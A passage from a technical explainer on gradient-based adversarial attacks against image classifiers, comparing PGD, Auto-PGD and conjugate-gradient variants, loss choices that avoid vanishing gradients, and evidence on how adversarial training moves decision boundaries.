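The stronger argument for plain PGD is that it needs less computation. Auto-PGD uses its whole budget on every image that survives, because the cycle-based stopping rule doesn't work for an attack with momentum and a changing step size. On these three models, PGD with cycle detection and no jumps used 12 to 14 times fewer iterations on the surviving images. Doldo and colleagues recommend running it first and saving slower attacks for the images it fails to break.

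### Conjugate-gradient attacks

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size but still takes its direction mostly from the current gradient. Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), introduced by Yamamura and colleagues in 2022, keeps Auto-PGD's step-size rule but changes the direction. Its approach is based on the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and optimisation problems.

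When the loss surface is shaped like a narrow ridge, much steeper across than along its length, following the gradient makes the search zigzag and advance slowly. To avoid this, the conjugate gradient method combines the current gradient with the previous direction so that a new move doesn't undo the progress of the last one. On a quadratic function of n variables with a single optimum, it needs at most n steps if each step has the ideal length. This guarantee doesn't carry over to attacks because a neural network's loss is not quadratic.

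Write gₜ for the gradient of the loss at update t and sₜ for the search direction. ACG computes

yₜ = gₜ₋₁ − gₜ,

βₜ = −⟨gₜ, yₜ⟩ / ⟨sₜ₋₁, yₜ⟩,

sₜ = gₜ + βₜ · sₜ₋₁,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + αₜ · sign(sₜ) ),

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the denominator is zero, ACG sets β to zero and follows the plain gradient.

For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, the last gradient and the last direction were both (1.0, 0.2), and the new gradient is (−0.4, 0.3). The first pixel has overshot, so PGD would move it back. In ACG, y is (1.4, −0.1), β is about 0.43 and the new direction is about (0.03, 0.39). The first entry is still positive, so ACG keeps increasing the first pixel even though its current gradient is negative.

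ACG starts with a step of 2ε and uses Auto-PGD's checkpoints and halving conditions. When it halves the step, it returns to the best point and restores the direction the attack was following there.

Yamamura and colleagues tested 64 models in 2022, using the margin loss and 100 iterations per run. ACG successfully attacked more images than Auto-PGD on all but one model. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, with five runs each, ACG's success rate was 0.2 to 1.0 points higher on 16 and 0.2 points lower on the other. A single run of ACG, starting from the original image, matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of all the models. The two attacks took nearly the same time in one test, with a single run lasting 6 minutes 57 seconds for ACG and 6 minutes 45 seconds for Auto-PGD.

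These gains are larger than Auto-PGD's typical gain over the best fixed step. They come from a different kind of search, in which ACG moves the picture further at each update and the wrong class with the largest logit changes more often during a run. Random output directions and target classes vary the wrong class between restarts, and ACG does some of this within one run. In a plot of success against iterations, Auto-PGD's curve was almost flat early on, while ACG's was still rising at the end of the 100 iterations. The 2022 paper shows this plot for one model and reports the same trend on others.

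### ReACG and the effect of the budget

In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues found that the coefficient β in ACG can grow too large. It was below 10 at several iterations but reached about 500 at others. When β is that large, the previous direction outweighs the new gradient, and the attack repeats its last move. Their revised attack, ReACG, checks whether β is larger than the average ratio of the gradient's entries to those of the previous direction. If it is, ReACG recomputes β from gradients scaled to unit length and keeps the smaller value.

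ReACG also changes the checkpoints. An automatic search on five CIFAR-10 networks produced the parameters 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08, which replace Auto-PGD's 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack keeps its 2ε step almost twice as long as Auto-PGD does. The smallest possible step is ε/32.

In the same search, Yamamura and colleagues compared six sets of constants, including Croce and Hein's, on the five networks with two losses. For any one network and loss, the best and worst sets differed by at most 0.26 points. This suggests that the exact positions of the checkpoints matter little, although the test used ReACG rather than Auto-PGD.

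Yamamura and colleagues then compared ReACG, Auto-PGD and ACG on 30 models, the top ten on RobustBench for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in October 2023. Each attack ran once for 100 iterations. With the margin loss, ReACG gave the lowest robust accuracy on 25 models, Auto-PGD on three and ACG on two. With the difference of logits ratio, ReACG gave the lowest on 28 and Auto-PGD on two. They reported that ReACG typically lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points more than Auto-PGD and 0.1 to 0.4 points more than ACG.

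Auto-PGD beat ReACG only on models from one earlier paper by Bai and colleagues, which aims to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On their CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with the margin loss reduced accuracy to 69.42%, while ReACG reduced it to 70.10%. ReACG still fooled the model on some images that Auto-PGD missed, so an evaluator would benefit from running both.

Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and ReACG with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. On the CIFAR models, ReACG was stronger up to about 200 iterations, and ACG was stronger from 400. On ImageNet, ReACG was stronger at every number of iterations. ReACG also stayed ahead when both attacks had several random restarts, so the reversal on CIFAR seems to depend on the length of a single run rather than on total computation. The comparison across iteration counts did not include Auto-PGD, so it doesn't show how Auto-PGD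 would rank at 1,000 iterations.

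## Why does PGD stall on some models however long it runs?

PGD stalls when the gradient rounds to zero, when small peaks cover the loss surface, or when randomness in the model blurs the gradient. Running longer doesn't help if the gradient is zero, but changing the loss function usually does, with no extra computation. On a bumpy surface, extra computation helps if the attack uses larger steps and many restarts, sometimes thousands. Averaging several gradients per step deals with randomness, and the usual setting makes each step take 20 times as much computation.

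### When the gradient rounds to zero

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp(z(j)).

If the true class's logit z(y) rises slightly, the loss falls at the rate 1 − p(y). If the logit of a wrong class i rises, the loss rises at the rate p(i). The gradient with respect to the picture is therefore

∇ₓL = −(1 − p(y)) · ∇ₓz(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇ₓz(i),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p(y), so every term shrinks in proportion to the model's doubt about the true class. Dividing the whole gradient by 1 − p(y) leaves a sensible direction, which lowers the true logit and raises a weighted average of the wrong ones.

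Under the maximum norm, the shrinking matters only because computers round very small numbers to zero. PGD uses just the sign of each gradient entry, which doesn't depend on the entry's size unless the entry rounds to zero. The sign is then zero, and the step leaves that input coordinate unchanged.

Multiplying both logits by 10 is enough to stall PGD on the toy picture from the first section. The classifier still gives every picture in the ball the same label as before, but the cat logit at the start rises from 2.3 to 23. The exact gradient is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the first pixel and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the second. Single-precision numbers, the usual format, can store values that small, but the computer calculates the gradient by subtracting p(cat) from 1, and p(cat) has already rounded to exactly 1. The dog logit is constant, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Both gradient entries therefore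 come out as zero, and PGD stays at (100, 150) however long it runs.

In a real network the wrong logits also depend on the image, so the gradient vanishes in two stages. In single precision, p(y) rounds to 1 once the true logit leads by about 17, and the gradient loses the term that lowers the true logit. The wrong-class terms remain until the lead reaches roughly 90 to 100, where their probabilities round to zero. In half precision, which some developers use to speed up training, the first stage begins at a lead of about 8.

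Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem in 2020 on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published the year before. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images, after dividing the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, although it doesn't change any predictions.

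The table shows what other attacks did to the same network on the full test set.

| Attack | Loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, six versions, 5 runs of 100 steps | Cross-entropy | 78.94 for every version |
| Auto-PGD, 1 run of 100 steps | Cross-entropy | 79.67 |
| PGD, same six versions | Margin | 40.21 to 42.30 |
| PGD, same six versions | Difference of logits ratio | 44.45 to 57.45 |
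| Auto-PGD, 9 target classes | Targeted logits ratio | 41.16 |
| Square Attack (random search) | No gradient | 47.99 |
| AutoAttack, all four attacks | Several | 40.22 |

With cross-entropy, the six fixed-step versions of PGD from the previous section all ended at exactly the same figure, as expected if the attack never moves on the surviving images. Auto-PGD's schedule couldn't help either, because halving a step of zero still gives zero. Using five starts instead of one gained less than a point, because random starts barely change the logits.

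Changing the loss removed almost 40 points at once, even for plain PGD with a fixed step.

Vanishing gradients may not explain every failure of this kind. Pang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss. It still classified 89.48% of images correctly under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but none under the targeted attack in the table. An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked it the most robust model in the table. Croce and Hein don't report whether the network's gradients were zero.

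### Losses that keep their gradient

Dividing the logits works, but the attacker has to choose the divisor. If it is too small, the gradient still vanishes. If it is very large, the probabilities become nearly equal, and the attack raises the average of the wrong logits instead of the largest one.

The margin loss, which comes from the attack by Carlini and Wagner, needs no divisor. It is the largest wrong logit minus the true one:

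margin loss = maxᵢ≠ᵧ z(i) − z(y).

The gradient of the margin loss is the slope of the leading wrong logit minus the slope of the true logit, and it has no factor that depends on the model's confidence. On the toy picture with multiplied logits, the gradient is (2, 4) at the start, and PGD takes the same path as on the original classifier.

The margin loss is also positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the first section's made-up example, cross-entropy is higher at a point with probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where the model is right, than at a point with 0.45 and 0.55, where it is wrong. The margin loss is −0.29 at the first point and +0.20 at the second, so it ranks them correctly.

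Croce and Hein point out that the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient as well. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the scale out. Sort the logits from largest to smallest and call them z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Then

DLR = −( z(y) − maxᵢ≠ᵧ z(i) ) / ( z₁ − z₃ ).

With logits of 10, 7 and 2 and the first class correct, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying the logits by 100 or adding 50 to each of them leaves it at −3/8. The loss is between −1 and 0 for any image the model classifies correctly, and becomes positive when the predicted label changes.

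DLR's denominator lets the attack raise the loss by lowering the third-highest logit, which does nothing to change the label. The attack can also raise the loss by lifting the second logit or lowering the true one. With logits of 10, 7 and 6.5, the loss is six times as sensitive to the third logit as to the true one. This may be why DLR did worse than the plain margin on Atzmon's network, where it left 57.45% accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 44.62% with steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein don't examine the reason.

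Across the 43 models tested, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, comparing the best result for each loss on each model. The largest gap came on a model by Wang and Zhang, which kept 56.71% accuracy under the margin loss and 35.15% under DLR. The average difference across models is only about one point with Auto-PGD, so DLR is mostly useful for avoiding bad failures.

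AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −( z(y) − z(t) ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 ).

The denominator has to change because the original one equals the numerator when the model is right and the target class has the third-largest logit. The loss would then be constant at −1, with zero gradient. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this.

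Across 49 models, Auto-PGD was at most 12 points behind the best attack in the ensemble when it used the targeted DLR loss, and up to 89 points behind when it used cross-entropy. But 12 points is still a large error, and Auto-PGD with targeted DLR also fails on models whose gradients are useless under any loss.

### Newer losses fix a different fault

The 2025 Probability Margin Attack replaces the logits in the margin loss with probabilities. Its loss also orders the two made-up points correctly, with values of −0.10 and +0.10.

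It doesn't prevent vanishing gradients, however. With two classes the loss equals 1 − 2p(y), and its gradient contains the same factor, 1 − p(y), that shrinks the cross-entropy gradient. With more classes the factor is more complicated, but the gradient still goes to zero as p(y) approaches 1. An evaluator who suspects that a model is overconfident should therefore prefer a loss based on logits.

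*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) deals with attacks on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a photograph, for instance as road, car or sky. One perturbation has to change thousands of labels. The usual attack averages the cross-entropy over all the pixels. The gradient of cross-entropy is largest where the true class has a probability near zero, so the attack keeps pushing on pixels that are already wrong and neglects pixels that the model still labels correctly and confidently.

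Their loss for a pixel whose true class has probability p is

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

which turns into ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). Take a pixel that is right with p = 0.9 and another that is wrong with p = 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the push on the true logit is 0.1 for the first and 0.99 for the second. With q = −1 the multiplier is p², and the pushes become 0.081 and 0.0001. A lower q moves the attack's effort towards more confident pixels. The push peaks near p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0.

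No single q was best on every model, so the attack raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the run. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates on separate validation data. They ran every attack for 300 Auto-PGD iterations from one random start. On an adversarially trained model for the Pascal VOC photographs at ε = 12/255, pixel accuracy was 53.1% with cross-entropy and 30.7% with the new loss. Masked cross-entropy, a simpler fix that ignores pixels that are already wrong, gave most of this gain and lowered accuracy to 31.5%. At ε = 4/255, the gap between cross-entropy and the new loss was much smaller, with accuracies of 89.0% and 88.7%.

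The idea doesn't help against an ordinary image classifier under the maximum norm. With a single label, the gradient has only one multiplier, p^(1−q), which is positive and so doesn't change any signs. PGD would take the same steps for every q. Auto-PGD would too, apart from rounding, because L_q rises whenever cross-entropy rises, so the step size would halve at the same checkpoints.

### Rugged loss surfaces

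PGD can stall even when its gradients are accurate. If the loss surface has many small peaks, it climbs the nearest one and stays there, although a much higher peak may lie elsewhere in the ball.

The clearest case of PGD stalling involves three additions to the training loss that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training pictures. Adversarial logit pairing does the same for a picture and its adversarial example. The first two need no attack during training, so they take far less computation than adversarial training, and they appeared to give substantial robustness.

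Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained such models themselves and tested them with stronger attacks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 1,000 MNIST test digits. The budget is ε = 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is the usual 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Model | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
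|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |

The accuracy of the logit-squeezing model fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, while the adversarially trained model lost only 7 points. Vanishing gradients probably don't cause the stall, because squeezing keeps the logits small. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions around an image and found a distorted surface that can contain many local maxima.

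The middle column changes two settings at once, so it doesn't show how much of the 32-point drop comes from the larger step and how much from the longer run. The default attack also uses the 2017 MNIST settings, which can't move a pixel across the whole ball. Mosbach and colleagues varied both settings in a grid on 1,000 digits, for logit squeezing, clean logit pairing and adversarial training. The default settings gave a weaker attack than larger steps with more iterations. A step of 50 is about two thirds of ε, so the attack jumps over small peaks that a step of 2.55 would climb.

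Even 200 large steps left 39.0% of the images correctly classified, and restarts then fooled the model on most of those. For the model trained with clean logit pairing, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual digit images. On some images, the loss passed 2.30, the level above which the model must be wrong, only when the run began from a good starting point. These are the images with a small chance of success per run in the restart formula.

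Ten thousand runs of 200 steps take 2 million gradient computations for every digit that survives, which is too many for a routine check.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs, against masked gradients. On the logit-squeezing model, one SPSA run of 200 steps left 54.1% accuracy, a worse result for the attack than PGD's 39.0%. Estimating the slope another way doesn't help when the slope is already correct but leads to a low local maximum of the loss.

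Weak settings can also reverse the ranking of defences. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy under 10 steps of size 2/255, while adversarial training kept 16.0%. After 100 runs of 400 steps of size 4/255, logit squeezing kept 1.7% and adversarial training 6.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a model that Kannan's group had released with adversarial logit pairing kept 31.8% under a weak attack, while an adversarially trained model kept 25.5%. Under a stronger attack, the logit pairing model kept 3.6% and the adversarially trained model 16.3%.

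In the extreme case the surface has jumps. A 2020 defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its output changes abruptly as the picture changes. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR reduced this to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which doesn't follow the slope, reduced it to 20.44%. Extra computation helped only Square Attack, which reached 8.0% on 500 pictures when Croce and Hein gave it 10 restarts and twice as many queries.

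### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A recent claim concerns models that seem to defeat PGD because of their training. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats classification as a one-step decision problem. The network picks a label at random, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time uniformly. It earns a reward of 1 if the label is right, and training makes rewarded choices more likely.

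One experiment used PGD to attack a six-layer CIFAR-10 network under the Euclidean norm, which measures the length of the whole change instead of the largest change to one pixel. Each step divides the gradient by its length and moves the image a distance of 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. After 250 steps, with the total change limited to a length of 7.0, an ordinarily trained network kept 5.0% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning version kept 55.8%.

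Zou and colleagues measured the gradients along the way. On the ordinary network, consecutive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the other network the similarity was about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled. Its gradients were also shorter, at about 0.1 against 0.6. They conclude that PGD fails on such models within a practical number of steps, and they prove a bound on how much the loss can rise after τ steps of length α:

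L(x_τ) − L(x₀) ≤ α · (sum of the gradient lengths) + ½ · S · α² · τ,

where S limits how fast the gradient can change.

The bound is correct but explains less than it seems to, because short gradients don't in themselves make an attack harder. Dividing the loss by ten makes every gradient and the bound ten times smaller, but PGD takes exactly the same path because it divides each gradient by its length. The gradient's unsteady direction is a better explanation, and it resembles the bouncing that smaller steps cure. Zou and colleagues don't report longer runs, restarts or other step sizes for the Euclidean attack, so we can't tell from their data whether the network resists PGD or only these settings.

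They also tried stronger standard attacks, and the reinforcement-learning network's advantage nearly disappeared. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 16.71% accuracy on that network and 15.42% on the ordinary one. After Square Attack, the figures were 11.96% and 11.6%. They give the budget for these tests as 7.0 without naming the norm. The results are close to those of their maximum-norm PGD at 8/255, so the budget was probably 7/255 under that norm. If so, the fall from 55.8% to 16.71% is partly due to a different norm ball.

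Two other results prove that the Euclidean attack missed adversarial examples:

- Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, within the same Euclidean radius of 7.0, left the reinforcement-learning network with 8.29% accuracy. Its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that.
- A change of at most 16/255 per pixel has a Euclidean length of at most 16/255 × √3,072 = 3.48, so the whole maximum-norm ball fits inside the Euclidean ball of radius 3.5. PGD left 4.18% in the smaller ball and 65.52% in the larger one.

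The Euclidean attack was also suspiciously weak on ordinary networks. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy at radius 7.0, and a pre-trained version kept 67.6%. Undefended networks usually drop to about zero under maximum-norm attacks of radius 8/255, whose perturbations all fit inside a Euclidean ball of radius 1.74, well within the 7.0 allowed here. Zou and colleagues instead credit the architecture for the remaining accuracy.

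Vanishing gradients could account for all of this. The pre-trained ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its training pictures correctly, and such networks tend to be extremely confident, which can make their loss gradients tiny. Code that divides a gradient by its length usually includes a guard against division by zero, and this guard turns a tiny gradient into a tiny step. That would stall the Euclidean attack but not the sign-based one. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by repeating the Euclidean attack with a margin loss.

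Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training was more robust. On CIFAR-10 the combined model kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, against 24.87% for adversarial training alone. After Square Attack, the figures were 32.41% and 19.55%. However, reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 epochs and ordinary training for 100, so the combined model seems to have had about twenty times as much adversarial training, which may explain some of the lead. On CIFAR-100 the lead shrank to about one percentage point after all the attacks. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no attack designed for reinforcement-learning models.

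### Models with built-in randomness

Some defences add noise to the image or the network, so the same image gives a different output and gradient on each pass. PGD then follows a gradient that is partly noise.

Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.2 and each pass adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single gradient is right only 58% of the time. Averaging 20 gradients at the same point cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √20, to 0.22, and the sign of the average is right 81% of the time.

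Croce and Hein adopted this averaging, called expectation over transformation, for randomised defences in 2020. Their Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients per update, so a run of 100 iterations needs 2,000 gradient computations. They ran it once with cross-entropy and once with untargeted DLR, for a total of 4,000 per picture. The two Auto-PGD attacks in AutoAttack need 1,000 against a model without randomness. The number of gradient computations can therefore be 20 times the number of iterations in a report.

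Cross-entropy beat DLR on all nine tests of randomised models, though DLR usually does better. Croce and Hein note that maximising cross-entropy drives the model's confidence in the true class as low as it can. A randomised model may classify an image just past the decision boundary correctly on the next pass, so an attack needs to push the image well beyond it.

The ensemble lowered accuracy far below the published figures. The ME-Net defence rebuilds each picture from a random selection of its pixels. Its developers had reported 52.8% accuracy for a version with adversarial training, but accuracy under the ensemble was 26.3% on 1,000 pictures. Croce and Hein changed the schedule and the losses as well as the averaging, so this drop doesn't show how much averaging alone contributed.

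An attack can also use the extra gradients to take more steps instead of averaging them. Over twenty small steps, each with its own noisy gradient, the noise partly cancels. Plain PGD can do this if its steps are small enough. It is riskier for Auto-PGD, because noise makes the loss fall on many updates, and the 75% rule then halves the step size before the search has slowed. On the random-state network of Habibi and colleagues from the previous section, plain PGD did about as well with 2,500 gradients as the ensemble did with 4,000.

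Randomness in a model can also cause an attack to count chance errors as successes. Suppose a model misclassifies a clean picture on 2% of passes. An attack that checks the label after each of 100 steps has an 87% chance of recording at least one error, even if it never changes the picture. Here a longer run would make the model look less robust than it is. Croce and Hein avoid this by fixing the adversarial examples first and then measuring accuracy on them over five fresh passes.

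### Which stalls more steps can cure

When the gradient is zero, PGD stays at the same point however many steps it takes. Switching to a logit-based loss adds no computation per step, so it makes sense to try that before running more iterations.

Once a run has settled on a rugged loss surface, more steps from the same start help little. Larger steps and new starts help, but the compute they may need has no clear limit. On the logit-squeezing model, one strong run missed adversarial examples for at least 34% of the digits.

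Of these causes, only gradient noise can be reliably overcome with more computation, provided the steps are small or each step averages several gradients. Averaging won't help if the underlying loss is flat or rugged, because the averaged gradient will still be uninformative.

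## Do adversarially trained models make attackers take more steps?

Adversarially trained models mostly don't make attackers take more steps. When an attack can break a photograph, it needs about three steps whether the model is adversarially trained or undefended. Adversarial training protects the other photographs by moving the model's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, out of the epsilon-ball. This account fits CIFAR and ImageNet well and MNIST less well. These step counts are also weaker evidence than they look, because they depend on the step size and leave out every input that the attack failed to break.

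### Two explanations for higher accuracy

Suppose an attack breaks each of 100 pictures within five steps on an ordinary model, but breaks fewer of them after adversarial training. The adversarial examples may still be in the ball but take more steps to reach, for instance because the loss surface has become more curved. If every picture took 20 times as many steps, a 10-step attack would break none of them and a 100-step attack would break all 100.

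Adversarial training may instead have moved the decision boundary out of the perturbation ball for 60 of the 100 pictures and changed little for the other 40. Attacks of five steps and 1,000 steps would then both break those 40.

The two explanations predict different distributions of steps to success, the number of iterations an attack needs before the model first misclassifies a given image. If training slows the attack down, the whole distribution shifts towards higher counts, and many images are first misclassified at step 50, 200 or 800. If training moves the decision boundary, the attack succeeds on some images as quickly as before and never succeeds on the others, with hardly any in between.

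In 2017, Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as moving the decision boundary. In their sketch, a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through some of the squares (the epsilon-balls) around them. A boundary that goes around every square has to bend much more, so a network needs more capacity to learn it. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that even large networks hardly reach zero error on their adversarial training examples within 100 epochs. A network that can't fit every ball will probably move the boundary out of some balls and leave it inside others.

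### How quickly the breakable pictures fall

Doldo and colleagues also counted the steps in their 2025 attacks on 12 robust models. Each attack started from the original picture and took up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. The table shows the share of correctly classified pictures on which the attack succeeded, calculated from the published accuracies, and how many steps it took on those pictures.

| Model | Dataset | Share that fell (%) | Median steps | Mean steps |
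|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 16.8 | 3 | 3.84 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 24.2 | 3 | 3.58 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 24.9 | 3 | 3.61 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 27.7 | 3 | 3.66 |
| XCiT-S12 | ImageNet | 41.1 | 3 | 3.88 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 35.9 | 3 | 2.95 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 45.0 | 3 | 3.23 |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 47.3 | 2 | 7.96 |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 49.8 | 3 | 7.54 |
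| ResNet-18 (R18_ddpm) | CIFAR-10 | 28.6 | 3 | 3.18 |
| Wide ResNet with extra data | CIFAR-10 | 30.9 | 3 | 4.77 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 35.6 | 3 | 4.52 |

The median was also three on the undefended ResNet-50 from the first section, with the same ε (4/255) and step size as on the robust ImageNet models. The CIFAR runs used ε = 8/255, and Doldo and colleagues report no undefended CIFAR model for comparison.

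The robust models differed in how often the attack succeeded, but hardly in how many steps it took. It succeeded on 41% of the images against XCiT-S12 and 17% against MixedNUTS, with averages of 3.88 and 3.84 steps respectively.

The means also limit how many successful attacks could have taken many steps. Every successful attack takes at least one step, so if a share f of them took 100 steps or more, the mean would be at least 1 + 99f. On ConvNeXt-L, the mean is 3.61, so f is at most 2.6%. On Improving_edm, which has the highest mean, f is at most 7%.

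This is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. To explain the surviving pictures, adversarial training would have to raise the number of steps an attack needs from three to more than 1,000 for at least half of the pictures, leave the others at three, and put almost none in between.

Mądry and colleagues' loss curves also suggest that adversarial training does more than slow the attack. The loss levelled off much lower on robust networks than on ordinary ones, and the final losses on the two kinds of network were still far apart after 100,000 random starts per picture. If adversarial training only slowed the attack, the loss on robust networks would climb more gradually but end about as high.

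The MNIST results fit this pattern less well. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 6.4% after a single step of full size, so one step was enough to break nearly every digit. Their adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. One step lowered that to 95.6%, and 20 runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. The single step broke a third as many digits as the longer attack, compared with three quarters as many images on the group's robust CIFAR-10 model. Adversarial training protected most of the digits, and a minority of them took much more computation to break.

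### What the median can't show

The choice of step size makes a low median number of steps likely on any model. Since t steps of size α change each pixel by at most tα, an attack that starts at the original picture needs at least d/α steps to reach an adversarial example at distance d, measured as the largest change to any pixel. If the attack succeeds at step t, the adversarial example is within tα of the original.

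With α = ε/4, any point in the ball is at most four steps away, so an attack that never has to reverse a pixel's direction succeeds within four steps or not at all, however robust the model is. The medians of two and three show that curvature seldom delays the attack, but they give little information about how far away the boundary is.

When the step size is small, the number of steps an attack needs reflects its distance from the decision boundary. Suppose ε is 8 levels and the boundary is 0.5 levels away on an ordinary model and 6 levels away on a robust one. With steps of 2 levels, the attack needs at least one step on the ordinary model and three on the robust one. With steps of 0.1 levels, it needs at least 5 and 60 respectively, so adversarial training seems to make the attack 12 times slower. But the attacker chooses the step size, and a larger step removes most of the difference.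 Only a loss surface that forces the attack to change direction requires extra steps that the attacker can't avoid by increasing the step size.

Equal medians also don't show that training had no effect on the remaining pictures, because a robust model's median covers a different set of pictures. In an invented example, an attack on an ordinary model uses ε = 4 levels and steps of 1 level. The pictures' distances to the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 4 levels, and the attack goes straight to the boundary, so it succeeds on a quarter of the pictures at each of steps one to four.

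Now suppose that adversarial training multiplies every distance by four. The attack can then break only the pictures that used to be within 1 level of the boundary, all of which used to take a single step. They are a quarter of the total, about the same share as on ConvNeXt-L, and their new distances are spread evenly between 0 and 4 levels. A quarter of them break at each of steps one to four, so the distribution of steps among the broken pictures is the same as before, although every picture is now four times as far from the boundary.

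To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to attack the same pictures on an ordinary and a robust model of the same design, using small steps, and compare the two models' step counts for each picture. Doldo and colleagues report only a summary for each model.

Their median also leaves out the attacks that failed. More than half of the correctly classified pictures survived on all 12 models, though only just on Improving_trades, so a median over all of those pictures would be above 1,000 steps on every model. That median matters to an attacker who wants to change the label of one particular picture. The median of three steps applies only if the attacker already knows that the picture can be broken.

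A longer or better attack would succeed on some of the pictures that survived. Doldo and colleagues say that some pictures need thousands of steps, more than their limit of 1,000. But a higher limit would add few successes, because on most of these models a failed run starts to repeat its path within 100 steps. Other attacks break a few more pictures in every hundred on some of the models. For these few pictures, adversarial training, or some side effect of it, raises the number of gradient computations an attack needs from a few to hundreds or thousands.

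### Where the boundary moved

Other studies measured the distance to the decision boundary instead of counting steps. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the average distance during training on simple image tasks. For adversarial training, PGD examples replaced half of the images in each batch. After the first epoch, the average distance stayed higher than in standard training, in both the maximum and Euclidean norms. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) also found that adversarial training increased the average distance from an image to the nearest error. That search stopped at a distance of 1, so the average probably understates the increase.

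*Not So Robust After All* (2023) seems to contradict this. It measured distances to the decision boundary with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses it. On a ResNet-18 trained against a 5-step PGD attack in the maximum norm, the average distance was less than the ε used in training.

Adversarial training can work even if the average distance to the boundary is below ε. If half the images were 0.3ε from the boundary and the other half 1.5ε, the average would be 0.9ε, but half the images would have no adversarial example in the ball. That is roughly what we would expect from robust accuracies near 50%.

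The clearest sign of a moved boundary is how quickly accuracy falls once the perturbation budget exceeds the training ε. Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at the training ε, and that on MNIST it dropped sharply just above that value. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (August 2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, with ε = 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. The network's robust accuracy was 72.98% at ε = 0.1 and 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

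Both attacks took 20 steps of ε/4 with three restarts, so doubling the budget ε doubled the length of each step without adding steps. The attack with the larger budget fooled the model on about 89% of the pictures that had survived the smaller one. On this model, the attacker had to change the pictures more but didn't need more steps.

### The trajectories from August 2026

The same study recorded what happened at each step of the attack on an ordinary model and two robust ones, trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. All three had the same design, with two convolutional layers and one final layer. The training loss for the robust models gave equal weight to clean and adversarial images.

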